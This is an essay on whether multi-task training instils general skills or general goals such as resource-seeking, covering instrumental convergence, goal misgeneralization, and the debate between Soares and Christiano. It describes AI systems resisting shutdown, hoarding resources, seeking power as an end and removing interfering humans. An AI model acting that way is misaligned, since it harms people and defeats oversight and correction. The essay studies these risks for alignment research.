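# Does training on many tasks give an AI general skills or general goals?

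## The question and the terms it needs

AI companies now train a single system on many different tasks, partly because this makes the system better at tasks it wasn't trained on. Researchers disagree about what carries over from the old tasks to the new ones. Some expect only general competence, meaning the perception, knowledge and planning skill that help with many tasks, whatever the goal. Others expect goals to carry over too, especially a goal like acquiring resources, which is useful in many tasks. The dispute belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and it draws on older arguments about what any goal-directed agent would have reason to do.

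An invented example illustrates the disagreement. A developer trains an agent on a hundred tasks in a simulated workshop and yard. The tasks include mending a fence, crossing a ditch and getting a box down from a high shelf. An axe, a rope and a crowbar always lie near the starting point. In eighty of the tasks, collecting them in the first minute raises the score. In the other twenty, the tools make no difference, and picking them up barely lowers the score. By the end of training, the agent collects the tools at the start of almost every attempt. The disagreement is about what training has stored in the agent.

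The agent may have stored knowledge of what tools do, such as that axes cut wood and ropes bear weight. It may have stored a planning procedure that looks ahead from the current task and selects tools whenever they would help. It may have stored a habit that familiar cues trigger regardless of what it now achieves, such as picking up an axe when it sees one by the starting point. Or it may have stored a standing drive to get tools even when the current task gives no reason to.

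All four are compatible with the same training score. A planner fetches the tools in the eighty tasks where they help and may skip them in the other twenty, which saves a few seconds but doesn't raise its score. An agent with the habit or the drive fetches them in all hundred and scores the same. Knowledge differs from the other three because it affects the score only when the agent has some way of using it to choose actions. A trained agent could easily have a mixture of the four. If carrying a crowbar lost points in the twenty tasks that don't need one, the planner would score higher, and further training would tend to weaken the habit and the drive.

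The developer then sets a new task for which the tools are useless, walking to a flag across open ground. The agent has enough experience of open ground to have learned that no tool will get it there sooner. In one version, the tools lie in their usual place. In another, they are a short detour from the path, in a latched cupboard of a kind the agent has never seen.

| What training stored | Tools in their usual place | Tools in an unfamiliar cupboard |
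|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what tools do | Nothing in the knowledge itself sends the agent to the tools | The same |
| A planning procedure | The agent walks past, since no plan with tools beats the plan without them | The agent walks past |
| A habit of picking tools up | The agent picks them up | The agent walks past, since the familiar cue is missing |
| A standing drive to have tools | The agent picks them up | The agent makes the detour and works out the latch |

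A single wasted detour would prove little. Suppose the developer swaps the crowbar for a rubber one that looks the same. A planner will still fetch it, because its facts are out of date, but will stop once it has seen the crowbar bend. The test is whether the agent keeps fetching the crowbar after seeing that.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each. Training had more boxes than keys. When the experimenters reversed this, the agent kept collecting keys, even though it could no longer use most of them. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing, in a new situation, a goal other than the one intended in training. But the agent's behaviour fits a habit of grabbing keys about as well as it fits a drive to have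 them, so saying that the agent has a goal goes a step beyond the behaviour.

### What an update leaves behind

Training changes the agent's policy, the learned rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. In modern systems, a neural network implements the policy, and its behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task and receives a reward, a number that represents how well the attempt went. After a batch of attempts, a program computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the expected reward would rise or fall with a small increase in each parameter. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that raises the expected reward. This step is called a gradient update. In the simplest methods, it makes the actions from better-than-usual attempts more likely and the actions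 from worse-than-usual attempts less likely. If the agent picked up an axe and then did well, it becomes more likely to pick one up in similar circumstances, but the calculation includes no information about why it picked up the axe.

In multi-task training each batch mixes attempts at different tasks, and the same parameters serve all of them. Write g₁ for the change that the first task alone would call for, g₂ for the second, and so on. The update is then proportional to their average:

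change in parameters = η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀₀) / 100

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the step size. Suppose there are 100 tasks. If 80 of them would each raise a parameter by one unit and the other 20 would not change it, the average push is 0.8. If only one task would raise it by one unit, the average is 0.01, and if 50 would raise it and 50 would lower it by that amount, the average is zero. Over thousands of updates, shared pushes add up while conflicting ones cancel. Real training programs rescale these steps, and a large network can keep separate parameters for tasks that conflict, so the arithmetic is only a guide. But it does explain why a change that helps on many tasks tends to stay.

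But the shared updates add up in the same way whatever the parameter does. Better knowledge of axes helps on the eighty tasks, and so does a better planner, a quicker reflex to grab the axe or a stronger drive to have one. The accumulation of updates is therefore a reason to expect training to store something general about tools, but not yet a reason to expect any one of these four over the others. When several would earn the same reward, something else has to determine which one training favours. Ngo and colleagues point to inductive biases, which are a training method's tendencies to favour some solutions, such as simple ones, over others that fit equally well.

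Large current systems complicate the question because other training shapes them before reward does. Ngo and colleagues assume a developer who first pretrains a network to predict a huge body of data, then applies reinforcement learning with human feedback on a wide range of computer-based tasks. Such a network would probably know what an axe is for before it received its first reward, so whatever the rewards add about tools need not be factual knowledge.

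In some agents, most of these candidates would sit in identifiable parts. PlaNet, an agent from 2018 that Ngo and colleagues use as an illustration, has one learned model that estimates the present state of its surroundings, another that predicts how an action will change that state, and a third that predicts reward. At every step it generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, estimates the total reward and refines its plan. Knowledge of tools would sit in the model that predicts the effects of actions, and planning is the search through possible sequences. A standing drive would show up as a reward model that assigns reward for holding tools. Habit has no obvious place, since PlaNet works out its plan afresh each time. Because the reward model is separate, it can be wrong even when the agent predicts the effects of its actions well, and better predictions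 then make the agent more competent at pursuing the wrong thing.

Most policies are a single network without such compartments, and their knowledge, planning and any goals are spread through the same parameters. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how much, if at all, such networks plan towards goals, but they expect this planning to increase as systems improve.

### Goals, strategies and drives

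Ngo and colleagues count a policy as planning towards goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Such a goal is final if the agent pursues the outcome for its own sake, and instrumental if the agent pursues it because it helps bring about another outcome. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) illustrates the difference with survival. Humans often seem to value their own survival as an end. An artificial agent might not value survival in this way but still try to survive, because surviving would let it do more to achieve its other goals.

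An agent follows a conditional strategy when it pursues something only if the current task makes it useful, as the workshop planner does with tools. An agent with a standing drive pursues the thing without checking whether it is useful, either because it stopped checking or because it never did. The two can look identical for as long as the thing stays useful, which may be a very long time for resources.

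The word "drive" can cause confusion because the most famous paper on the subject uses it for something else. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These included tendencies to protect and improve themselves, to keep their goals from being modified, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so it has reason to resist being switched off. It would play better with more computing power, so it has reason to get more. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference presentation of the paper, Omohundro said that the argument applied to systems built from neural networks as much as to any other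 kind, and that space, time, matter and free energy help with almost all goals.

The chess robot does not value computing power for its own sake. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, says that his drives are instrumental subgoals and that he calls them drives because they appear in such a wide variety of systems. On the definitions used here they are instrumental goals, and nothing in the chess example makes them standing drives. Bostrom thought the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests an inner tug that willpower may or may not resist. He observed that filing a tax return serves many human ends, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

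Bostrom gave the idea its usual form and its name, instrumental convergence. His thesis is that some instrumental values raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list is similar to Omohundro's: survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology, and more resources. These strategies are conditional, and Bostrom noted exceptions that people tend to forget. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own, and an agent without the technology to turn raw materials into anything useful may find that gathering more of them isn't worth the effort.

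In the same paper, Bostrom also proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is close to what general competence means here. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones a given course of training will produce, and Bostrom himself noted that a combination can be possible without being easy to build.

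In *Instrumental convergence*, a reference article on GreaterWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that an agent can pursue a convergent means without having a separate drive for it. Aeroplane passengers buy tickets because they want to go somewhere and expect the ticket to get them there, not because they enjoy buying tickets. Yudkowsky allows an exception. Some ways of developing an AI might produce an agent that values the means separately, much as natural selection gave humans a curiosity that goes beyond any calculation of what the knowledge is worth to them. Omohundro and Bostrom begin with an agent that already has a final goal and ask what it would have reason to do. The question about training begins earlier, with a process that rewards behaviour before there is any settled goal, so the exception might apply there.

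### Why the answer matters, and four views of it

Whoever sets an agent's goal controls how it uses its skills. If the workshop agent has learned only what tools do and how to plan with them, its owner can send it to the flag and it will leave the axe alone. A drive affects the agent's behavior whatever the goal. If the agent had a drive to collect tools, it would still spend effort on them under a new instruction, and the owner would have to change its training to remove the drive. A developer who finds the agent hoarding tools under one instruction would also need to know whether the instruction or a drive is the cause.

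An AI with skills but no drives would not necessarily be safe. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligent agent that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi. It would have reason to acquire resources without limit, even with no standing drive to do so. When an agent seeks resources only as a conditional strategy, the danger depends on its goal and situation, but a standing drive extends the danger to goals for which the resources are useless.

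Researchers hold four main views on whether training on many tasks produces general skills or general goals. The first is that shared training instils shared goals. Ngo and colleagues suggest that because many real-world tasks require resources, training could consistently reinforce a goal of acquiring them. The second is that skill at hard tasks cannot be separated from drive, because whatever gets a system past one obstacle after another is already a persistent push towards outcomes. The third view opposes both and holds that training builds skill that can serve any goal. The clearest example is a policy that receives its goal as an input. The fourth is that useful means do not become general goals. Thorstad (2026) does not go that far in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, but he questions the case that they do. He separates two claims in Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis,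 that something would help with many goals and that many agents will pursue it, and notes that the second is harder to establish. He argues that the leading defences of the thesis do not show that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity.

Much of the disagreement is about when training would favour a standing drive to acquire resources over a conditional strategy of acquiring them only when they help, and whether anyone could tell the two apart by watching what the agent does.

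## The view that shared training instils shared goals

Nobody can inspect the goals of an AI system that does not exist yet, so Ngo and colleagues predict them with a rule of thumb. They expect that, all else being equal, the more consistently a goal correlates with reward, the more likely a policy is to learn it. They then look for unwanted goals that would consistently correlate with reward. One of their examples is acquiring resources, which many real-world tasks require.

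They class the link between resources and reward as a spurious correlation, like the one that produced the key-collecting agent. The label doesn't quite fit, because resources help to cause the reward, whereas many spurious correlations are accidents of how someone built the training tasks, as when every useful door happens to be red. The link is spurious only in the sense that the developer cared about the result, such as a mended fence, and not about who held resources such as the axe.

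Ngo and colleagues make the argument in a few lines. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Reward does not distinguish means from ends. The agent receives one number for the mended fence, and nothing in that number marks the fence as the point of the exercise and the axe as a way of getting there.
2. Updates strengthen whatever computation preceded the reward.
3. If a means is common to many tasks, updates strengthen the computation behind it more often than the computation peculiar to any one task.
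4. The network may represent what the updates have strengthened as a goal, and that goal may then generalize to new situations.

The fourth premise is the disputed one. The second and third need only small corrections.

The second premise is slightly too broad, because an update changes a parameter only to the extent that the parameter affected the agent's choice of actions. A computation that ran but didn't influence the choice is not reinforced. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, draws out a consequence of the corrected premise in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He imagines an AI whose past rewards reinforced its thoughts about trash. It then learns that pressing a certain button would directly trigger an update. Turner sees no reason for it to press the button, since no past update has reinforced thoughts about getting updates. If he is right, an agent comes to care about the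 things it dealt with on the way to reward, which in many tasks include tools and money.

The third premise holds only up to a point, because many training methods compare each reward with a forecast of it and update the agent in proportion to the difference. Once the workshop agent collects tools on nearly every attempt, the forecast already includes the benefit, so training does almost nothing more to reinforce collecting them. How often a means is useful therefore helps to explain how the agent acquired the tendency, but is a poor guide to how strong the tendency will become.

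### From a strengthened computation to a goal

Richard Ngo wrote the first version of the paper alone, in August 2022. In it, he distinguished two ways a policy might choose actions. It might follow heuristics, going straight from a situation to an action without representing the action's consequences, or it might pursue goals, representing possible outcomes and choosing by how highly it values them. He thought most policies of the time mainly followed heuristics, but he found it hard to imagine a policy having a sophisticated strategy without in some sense representing what it was aiming for.

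That version lists curiosity, empowerment (roughly, keeping many options open) and making money as goals that could correlate with reward because they are useful in many environments. Ngo wanted policies to pursue these goals only as steps towards something else. His early example came from agents that DeepMind had trained on a large range of games in a simulated world. They had learned to experiment, use simple tools and switch to easier targets where they could. But Ngo calls these behaviours heuristics, so the example supports the first three premises but not the fourth.

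The later version gives two reasons to take the last step. The first is that networks learn concepts that carry over to new settings. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a language model, to follow instructions in English, and it then followed instructions in French too. Ngo and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned some representation of obedience that applied across languages. An agent with an equally general representation of "having resources" could pursue resources in places unlike any it had trained in. The second reason is that training tends to favour simple solutions. "Follow instructions" may be easier for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English", and "get resources" may likewise be easier than "get resources when the task calls for them". That would make the network more likely to learn the unrestricted goal.

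The simplicity argument is weaker for an agent that can already plan, because such an agent works out from the task when to get resources and needs no separate rule for this. The InstructGPT case also concerns a goal that the developers rewarded on purpose.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, considers the same possibility in *AI Goals Forecast* (2025), listing "proxies and/or instrumentally convergent goals" as one of several hypotheses about what advanced AIs will want. In its favour, he says that many such proxies would earn high reward in training, and that AI experiments and human evolution both provide some evidence for it. Against it, he says that the goals the developers intended would also earn high reward, and asks why training would not produce one of those. In the workshop, getting tools helps on eighty tasks out of a hundred, while doing the assigned task earns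 reward on all hundred. If consistent correlation with reward were all that mattered, training would favour the goal of doing the assigned task, which is awkward for the rule of thumb.

Ngo and colleagues can answer this, because they allow that a policy may learn several goals at once, some intended and some not. A drive to get tools could persist alongside the intended goal without having to outcompete it, as long as it rarely reduces the agent's reward.

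### Goals with exceptions

Even when the drive reduces reward, further training might not remove it. In an endnote, Ngo and colleagues say that a policy might learn the misaligned goal that correlates best with reward, along with narrow exceptions for the few cases where the correlation fails.

Suppose the twenty workshop tasks that don't need a crowbar all involve crossing water, and carrying a crowbar on those tasks loses points. Training could produce an agent that fetches the crowbar only when it would help, or one that always fetches it except near water. The two would behave identically on all hundred tasks. But if both were sent to the flag across dry, open ground, the first would leave the crowbar behind because it wouldn't help, while the second would take it because there is no water nearby. Kokotajlo describes a similar arrangement as an "if-else compromise", in which an AI pursues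 one goal under some condition and a different goal otherwise.

The resource claim depends on what counts as a goal, which Ngo and colleagues discuss in another endnote. They define a goal by what the policy consistently pursues, without separating final goals from instrumental ones. They add that "consistently" can be read strictly, so that a policy has a goal only if it pursues the outcome even when doing so isn't instrumentally useful. On the loose reading, a workshop planner that fetches tools whenever they help might count as having the goal of getting tools, and the claim that training reinforces this goal is hard to deny. On the strict reading, the planner doesn't have that goal, and the claim becomes a prediction that training produces a standing drive to get resources even when they aren't useful. The first three premises are enough for the loose claim, but the strict claim needs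 the fourth.

### How a means acquires a value

Many reinforcement learning agents learn to estimate value, which is the reward they can expect from a given state onward, rather than just the reward they receive at the current step. These estimates can therefore assign a number to a state that is only a means to later reward. The training process that Ngo and colleagues have in mind uses both an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates values.

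Let the workshop agent pass through three states on its way to mending a fence: empty-handed, axe in hand, timber cut. Finishing the fence brings a reward of 10, and nothing before that brings any. Each step of delay reduces the worth of a future reward by a tenth. Whenever the agent leaves a state, the program resets that state's estimate to the following sum:

new estimate = reward received on this step + 0.9 × current estimate for the next state

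Real programs usually move the estimate only part of the way, but the pattern is the same. All estimates start at zero, and the developer stops rewarding finished fences starting with the fourth attempt.

| After attempt | Reward for the fence | Empty-handed | Axe in hand | Timber cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 8.1 | 9 | 0 |
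| 5 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Value spreads backwards from the fence to the steps that lead to it. By the third attempt, the agent's estimate for holding an axe is 9, although holding an axe has never itself earned a reward. The 9 is a forecast of the reward from fences, not a desire for axes, and it falls to zero two attempts after fences stop earning reward. If the agent had the final goal of holding an axe, it would still value holding one when that no longer led to reward.

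The difference shrinks when updates stop. Ngo and colleagues assume that developers eventually stop training a system, and the policies they consider include ones that judge plans by a learned value estimate. If training ended after the third attempt, such a policy could go on treating an axe as worth 9 long after fences had ceased to matter. The difference also shrinks when the estimate ignores which task the agent is doing. Suppose an axe raises the expected score from 4 to 9 on eighty tasks, and the score is 9 either way on another twenty. Averaged over all hundred, having an axe is worth 9 and lacking one is worth 5 (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9). The estimate then credits the axe with 4 points even on the twenty tasks where it makes no difference. The article series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* uses "inner alignment" for the case where a plan's estimated value agrees with its eventual reward,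 and neither of these estimates meets that condition. An agent that chose its actions by them would behave, for a time at least, much as if it had a standing drive.

A worse failure follows if someone includes the value of a means in the reward itself. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse a model with three states. The agent starts in a common state that gives no reward and is slow to leave. From there it can move to a means, where it loses 1 point per step, and then to an end, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the start. If the large reward is 100 points and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step, an agent that always moves on averages 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. If the reward function wrongly gives the means 5 points per step, staying there forever yields 5 points per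 step, while moving on yields about 1.03. An agent that maximises this faulty reward therefore stays at the means and loses a point of true reward at every step, which is the worst result possible in the model.

Marklund and colleagues think this mistake can easily happen when developers learn a reward function from people's choices. Someone comparing two short clips of an agent may prefer one because of where the agent is heading. The usual method treats that choice as a judgement of only what the clip contains, so it records a promising position as a rewarding one. The paper discusses an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) in which an agent trained on learned rewards played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to cross a ladder to get a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

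Here a means does become an end. For systems trained on human judgements, this makes the first premise stronger than it needs to be, because the reward function rewards the means directly. But the mistake is in the reward function. An agent correctly rewarded only for mended fences might never come to value axes for their own sake.

### Power as a means and power as an end

The essay series *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) distinguishes three ways AIs might gain great power. They might pursue it as an instrumental goal, pursue it as a final goal, or gain it without aiming at it, for instance if people handed it to them. Ngo observed that most debate had been about power as an instrumental goal. Power as a final goal had received little study, though he thought it important.

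To seek power as a means, an AI needs goals large enough for power to be useful. It also has to work out that power would serve those goals, and follow that reasoning even to extreme outcomes. Ngo breaks this capacity down into six traits, including long-range planning, sensitivity to distant effects and the ability to revise a plan as circumstances change. He notes that an AI with power as its final goal might seek influence while lacking many of these traits. So if shared training does instil a drive to get resources, the drive could appear in systems too limited to reason their way to it.

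Ngo also suggests that such a goal might extend beyond the scale of the original tasks. An agent that has always been rewarded for accumulating resources in a small training environment might internalise the unbounded goal of "amassing as many resources as possible". He does not estimate how likely this is. His main analogy is human ambition, though he admits it is hard to say how much of people's pursuit of power comes from reasoning and how much from an evolved drive.

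In *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* (2024), Turner returned to the idea of power as a final goal, writing that AI agents might intrinsically prefer seeking power, in addition to any instrumental drives they gain. The essayist Gwern replied that he could see no difference between the two. He argued that an agent that keeps some savings or buys a little spare computing power, without being able to say what for, is behaving as any sensible agent would in an unpredictable world. He added that every agent at some level stops deliberating and acts, just as a muscle "intrinsically" contracts when signalled, though the movement still serves a purpose. According to another commenter's paraphrase, Turner answered that he meant an agent that seeks power for no further reason, not parts of the network carrying out some broader plan.

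Gwern makes a good point about reserves that might plausibly be useful. But it doesn't cover an agent that keeps gathering them when it has every reason to expect they won't be, which is the case where a drive and a strategy differ.

Such cases may be uncommon, and an endnote by Ngo and colleagues helps to explain why. Their paper lists acquiring resources both as a goal that training might reinforce and as a convergent instrumental goal, and they say this is no coincidence. What contributes to reward on many training tasks will probably be useful on many tasks after deployment, for roughly the same reasons. This makes the view more worrying, since a drive learned in training would remain effective outside it.

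### Whether wider training removes the drive

Ngo and colleagues concede that training on a wider range of tasks would reduce many spurious correlations. If useful doors are red in one set of tasks and blue or green in others, redness stops predicting reward. They think some correlations might still remain, such as the one between resources and reward.

Proponents of this view have good reason to treat resources differently from door colours. A developer can repaint doors, but resources help with most realistic tasks because of what the tasks are, so adding more realistic tasks mostly adds more cases in which getting resources helps. Adding tasks where resources make no difference does little to counter the tendency to seek them. When tools were useful on eighty of a hundred tasks, the average push towards fetching them was 0.8. Adding nine hundred tasks on which fetching tools neither helps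 nor hurts lowers that average to 0.08, which slows the growth of the tendency but does not reverse it.

Tasks that penalize gathering discourage an AI from learning it as a general goal. For example, a task might deduct points for taking a crowbar that isn't needed. How large the penalty must be, and when checking whether a tool is needed takes too much effort, depend on conditions the general argument doesn't specify.

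The endnote about exceptions doesn't rule out the drive, because an agent could still learn to fetch tools by default and memorise the cases where doing so makes it perform worse. That solution is simple when there is one kind of exception, such as tasks near water, but with hundreds of unrelated exceptions, "fetch tools when they will help" becomes the simpler rule, at least for an agent that can predict when they will. The preference for simplicity that Ngo and colleagues rely on would then favour that rule. Training on a wide range of tasks could therefore remove this correlation too, provided the added tasks include many different situations in which gathering resources is a mistake.

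## The view that skill at hard tasks cannot be separated from drive

Nate Soares (2023) argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* that an AI's skills and goals are much harder to separate once tasks become long and difficult, even if they seem separate in an agent that fetches tools only when they will help. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, was responding to a taunt about when the people who had predicted goal-seeking AI would change their minds, given that language models didn't seem to want anything. He pointed out that these models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and called the two observations "more-or-less the same fact". He would consider it a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, if AI began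 to succeed at such tasks without behaving more as though it wanted things.

Soares says a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. The definition leaves open what happens inside the system and whether it feels anything. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees, and a chess program has some of it because it steers the board towards checkmate however its opponent moves.

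### Why a long task needs steering

Soares's argument depends on there being no complete plan for a long real-world task, since a system with such a plan could carry out the steps without steering. In an earlier comment, which a reader quoted under the essay, he imagines writing out a biologist's research in advance. The plan would need a branch for every possible result of every experiment. Twenty experiments with ten possible results each would make 10²⁰ paths, while a biologist who reads each result as it arrives deals with only twenty results. A surprising result may also force the biologist to rethink the concepts behind the project, and the planner would have to do that rethinking in advance for every surprise that might occur.

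Soares applies this argument to the hope of using AI as an oracle, a system that only answers questions. Asked for a plan to solve a hard enough problem, the oracle might find none or run out of time and memory, which would make it useless. Or its answer might depend on something that steers events toward a goal, either a reasoner that runs as part of the plan while events unfold, or the oracle itself, taking in a stream of observations and returning one action at a time.

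An agent must also keep returning to the same target. If it drifts to a new one after each obstacle, it will rarely reach the original, especially on a long task. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of getting back on course after any one obstacle. It will still be on course after five obstacles 77% of the time, but after fifty only 8% of the time. To do about as well over fifty obstacles as over five, it needs a 99.5% chance at each. Soares concludes that success at long tasks probably requires a general ability to notice what has gone wrong, deal with it and turn back towards the target.

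His second claim, for which he says he offers even less argument, is that the system need not pursue the target its developers trained it on or asked for. It has to pursue something robustly, but he thinks this is more likely to be a mix of things that correlated with the intended target during training. He supports this by analogy with the evolution of human desires. The first claim implies that the system will be tenacious, but the conclusion that it will be tenacious about the wrong thing also depends on the second.

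### Tenacity from ordinary puzzles

Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument again in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which warns that artificial superintelligence would wipe out humanity. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, the online supplement to the chapter "Learning to Want", they again define wanting as behaviour, namely anticipating obstacles, adapting to change and staying focused on an outcome. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a reviewer for the blog Computational Complexity accepted that a cunning AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questioned whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences. The behavioural definition answers part of this objection because it makes no claim about inner desires, but it leaves open how far the behaviour will extend beyond the tasks where it was observed.

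Yudkowsky and Soares also concede, in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, that an AI might be able to cure Alzheimer's disease without a strong tendency to persist when it gets stuck, because the cure might turn out to be a fairly simple drug. They think cancer is more likely to require a persistent and strategic AI, and ageing more likely still. Their argument therefore gets stronger as problems get harder, with no fixed threshold, and they expect AI companies to keep pushing towards harder problems.

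They also think that nobody has to train for this behaviour specifically. They cite a computer-security exercise in which OpenAI's o1 behaved in a driven way although, they say, it had been trained to solve generic puzzles and not to hack. Updates shared across tasks could produce this behaviour. On a hard puzzle, an attempt that stops at the first dead end gets no reward, while one that tries a third or fourth approach sometimes does. This is true whatever the puzzle is about, so persistence may be useful for an even wider range of goals than money or tools. But training could be strengthening a procedure for getting past dead ends, with each puzzle supplying the target.

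### General competence as skill at common subgoals

A related argument rests on what tasks have in common. In *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, tailcalled (2022), a writer on the forum LessWrong, begins with the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that every method does equally well when averaged over all conceivable tasks. Doing sums correctly, for example, gains points on a test that rewards right answers but loses just as many on a test that penalizes them. Real life contains very few tests of the second kind, and real tasks share parts, so methods that handle those parts are useful for many tasks. tailcalled argues that general intelligence consists of such methods and would not exist if every goal needed its own method.

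Getting resources and power is one of the shared parts. The essay therefore concludes that almost any highly capable system will be good at getting power, and that customers will want it to be, since an AI that can earn money by itself is more useful.

This explains well why competence generalizes, but "good at getting power" describes a skill rather than a drive. The essay uses "instrumentally convergent" for anything that many tasks need, including multiplying large matrices, the arithmetic that neural networks run on. A network multiplies matrices in every task without any drive to do so. Earning money could likewise be just a strategy that a network uses only when a task calls for it.

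Logan Zoellner, replying to the essay, doubted that generality even comes from shared subgoals. He argued that factoring large numbers and playing Go have no subgoals in common, yet a learner that prefers simple hypotheses could do well at both. tailcalled answered that people use quite different algorithms for the two tasks, and that the tasks do share a need for computing power.

Erik Jenner accepted that impressive work requires some pursuit of power but not that it requires an unlimited amount. An AI that builds nanotechnology would need laboratories and computers. A search for the most reliable plan might also favour getting rid of any humans who could interfere. Getting rid of them would raise the chance of success, but the people who want the nanotechnology don't need the AI to do this and would much prefer one that lets them shut it down. In reply, tailcalled said that the useful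 question is which kinds of power-seeking to limit, and that an AI could build up a great deal of infrastructure while refusing to use it against the people it serves. Both positions allow for competence without the dangerous kind of drive, but neither explains how to train such an AI.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the most direct attack on Soares's argument in the comments under the essay. Suppose a system is asked which action would produce the most X, and it answers well, revising its advice as obstacles appear. If it does equally well when asked about Y, it is good at working out which actions lead to which results, and was never attached to X. A user can change what it "wants" by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk need a kind of wanting that people can't control or reliably test for. Christiano objected that the essay establishes the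 harmless kind by definition and then draws conclusions about the dangerous kind.

The book's supplement inadvertently gives him a good example. In *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares trace "wantlike" behaviour down to amoebas and thermostats. A thermostat set to 20 degrees will bring the room back to 20 when someone opens a window. But if someone turns the dial to 16, it will hold the room at 16 just as reliably and do nothing to protect the old setting. Another commenter made a similar point about chess programs, which plan brilliantly but do nothing to stop a person from tipping over the board.

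Defenders of Soares replied that he had claimed only that a system must want something, not that it must want the particular thing someone asks it to plan for. A person can describe how to destroy the world without wanting to destroy it, but they give the description for some reason, such as wanting to answer the question, and answering it serves further goals. On this view, an AI that could answer sufficiently hard and varied questions would probably have goals too, and answering questions would be unlikely to be its main one.

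That answer is consistent with what Soares wrote, but it makes his argument depend mostly on his second claim, which he hardly argued for. Christiano's system also satisfies the first claim, since it pursues whatever goal is given in the current prompt.

Christiano did expect more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, but he thought this was because they succeed across many contexts, not because they do longer tasks. He wrote that a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of settings is particularly likely to want reward, something that consistently accompanies it, or something that reward helped it get during training. This resembles the rule of thumb that Ngo and colleagues use, and it brings the second view closer to the first. Christiano also asked Soares to name a task that AI could not do until it wanted things, and to say what evidence would change his mind. That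 request is more pressing now that AI systems complete far longer tasks than they did in 2023.

### The model and the system around it

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. Developers can place it inside a program, often called a scaffold, that stores a goal, prompts the model for the next step, carries out that step, returns the result to the model and repeats. One commenter observed that someone who examined only the model might find no worrying goal in it, even though the combined system could persistently pursue an outcome. Developers have reasons to keep improving the system's ability to get past obstacles and to give it more freedom to act. The commenter suggested that a dangerous goal-seeker could therefore come about without anyone having trained a network that has goals of its own.

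If an AI's goal is a line of text in the scaffold, the owner can edit it. But if training has put the goal into the model, editing the text may change only the model's description of what it is doing.

Another participant asked why one couldn't query the model for a good action at each step. In the participant's example, an AI works towards an objective six months away, and a human rates each hour of its work by how well it seems to serve that objective. Such training might produce an AI that aims to satisfy the rater, not to achieve the objective itself. The participant conceded that this could make the AI less effective, because a rater will sometimes misjudge which steps help. Soares's point about surprises doesn't rule the scheme out, because the model sees each surprise before it chooses the next action.

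By the end of the exchange, one commenter on Soares's side had agreed that an AI that wants only what its prompt tells it to want would be very safe, but insisted that this still counts as wanting. The commenter treated how visible and controllable an AI's wants will be as a separate question. The disagreement was now much narrower. Both sides could accept that a capable system steers toward outcomes, but it remained open whether that steering would continue to follow its instructions.

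### A forecast about novels

One commenter proposed a test of Soares's claim that success at long tasks comes with wanting. Soares's example of a long task was writing a book series with lots of foreshadowing. The commenter gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would be able to write novels that did at least as well as a random novel from a typical American bookstore. The AI novels would have to win half the comparisons, judged by blinded human raters or by language models that agreed with humans at least 70% of the time on similar tasks. If AI could do this, the commenter was 85% confident that AIs about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Together, these estimates give roughly a 60% chance that such tool-like AIs could write good novels. If they could, that would count against Soares's claim.

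The second half of the forecast was the important one, and it had no agreed measure. Another participant pointed out that people were disagreeing about exactly the part the forecast left undefined, and a third thought that defining "tool-like" well enough would take substantial scientific progress. Christiano doubted that foreshadowing was much of a test anyway, because a writer can first decide what will happen and then plant the hints. The deadline passed and no one in the discussion reported running the comparison, so the forecast appears unresolved. A win for the AI novels would not have settled the matter, because Soares's supporters could have said that the AI that wrote them was no longer a mere tool.

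### Three things called persistence

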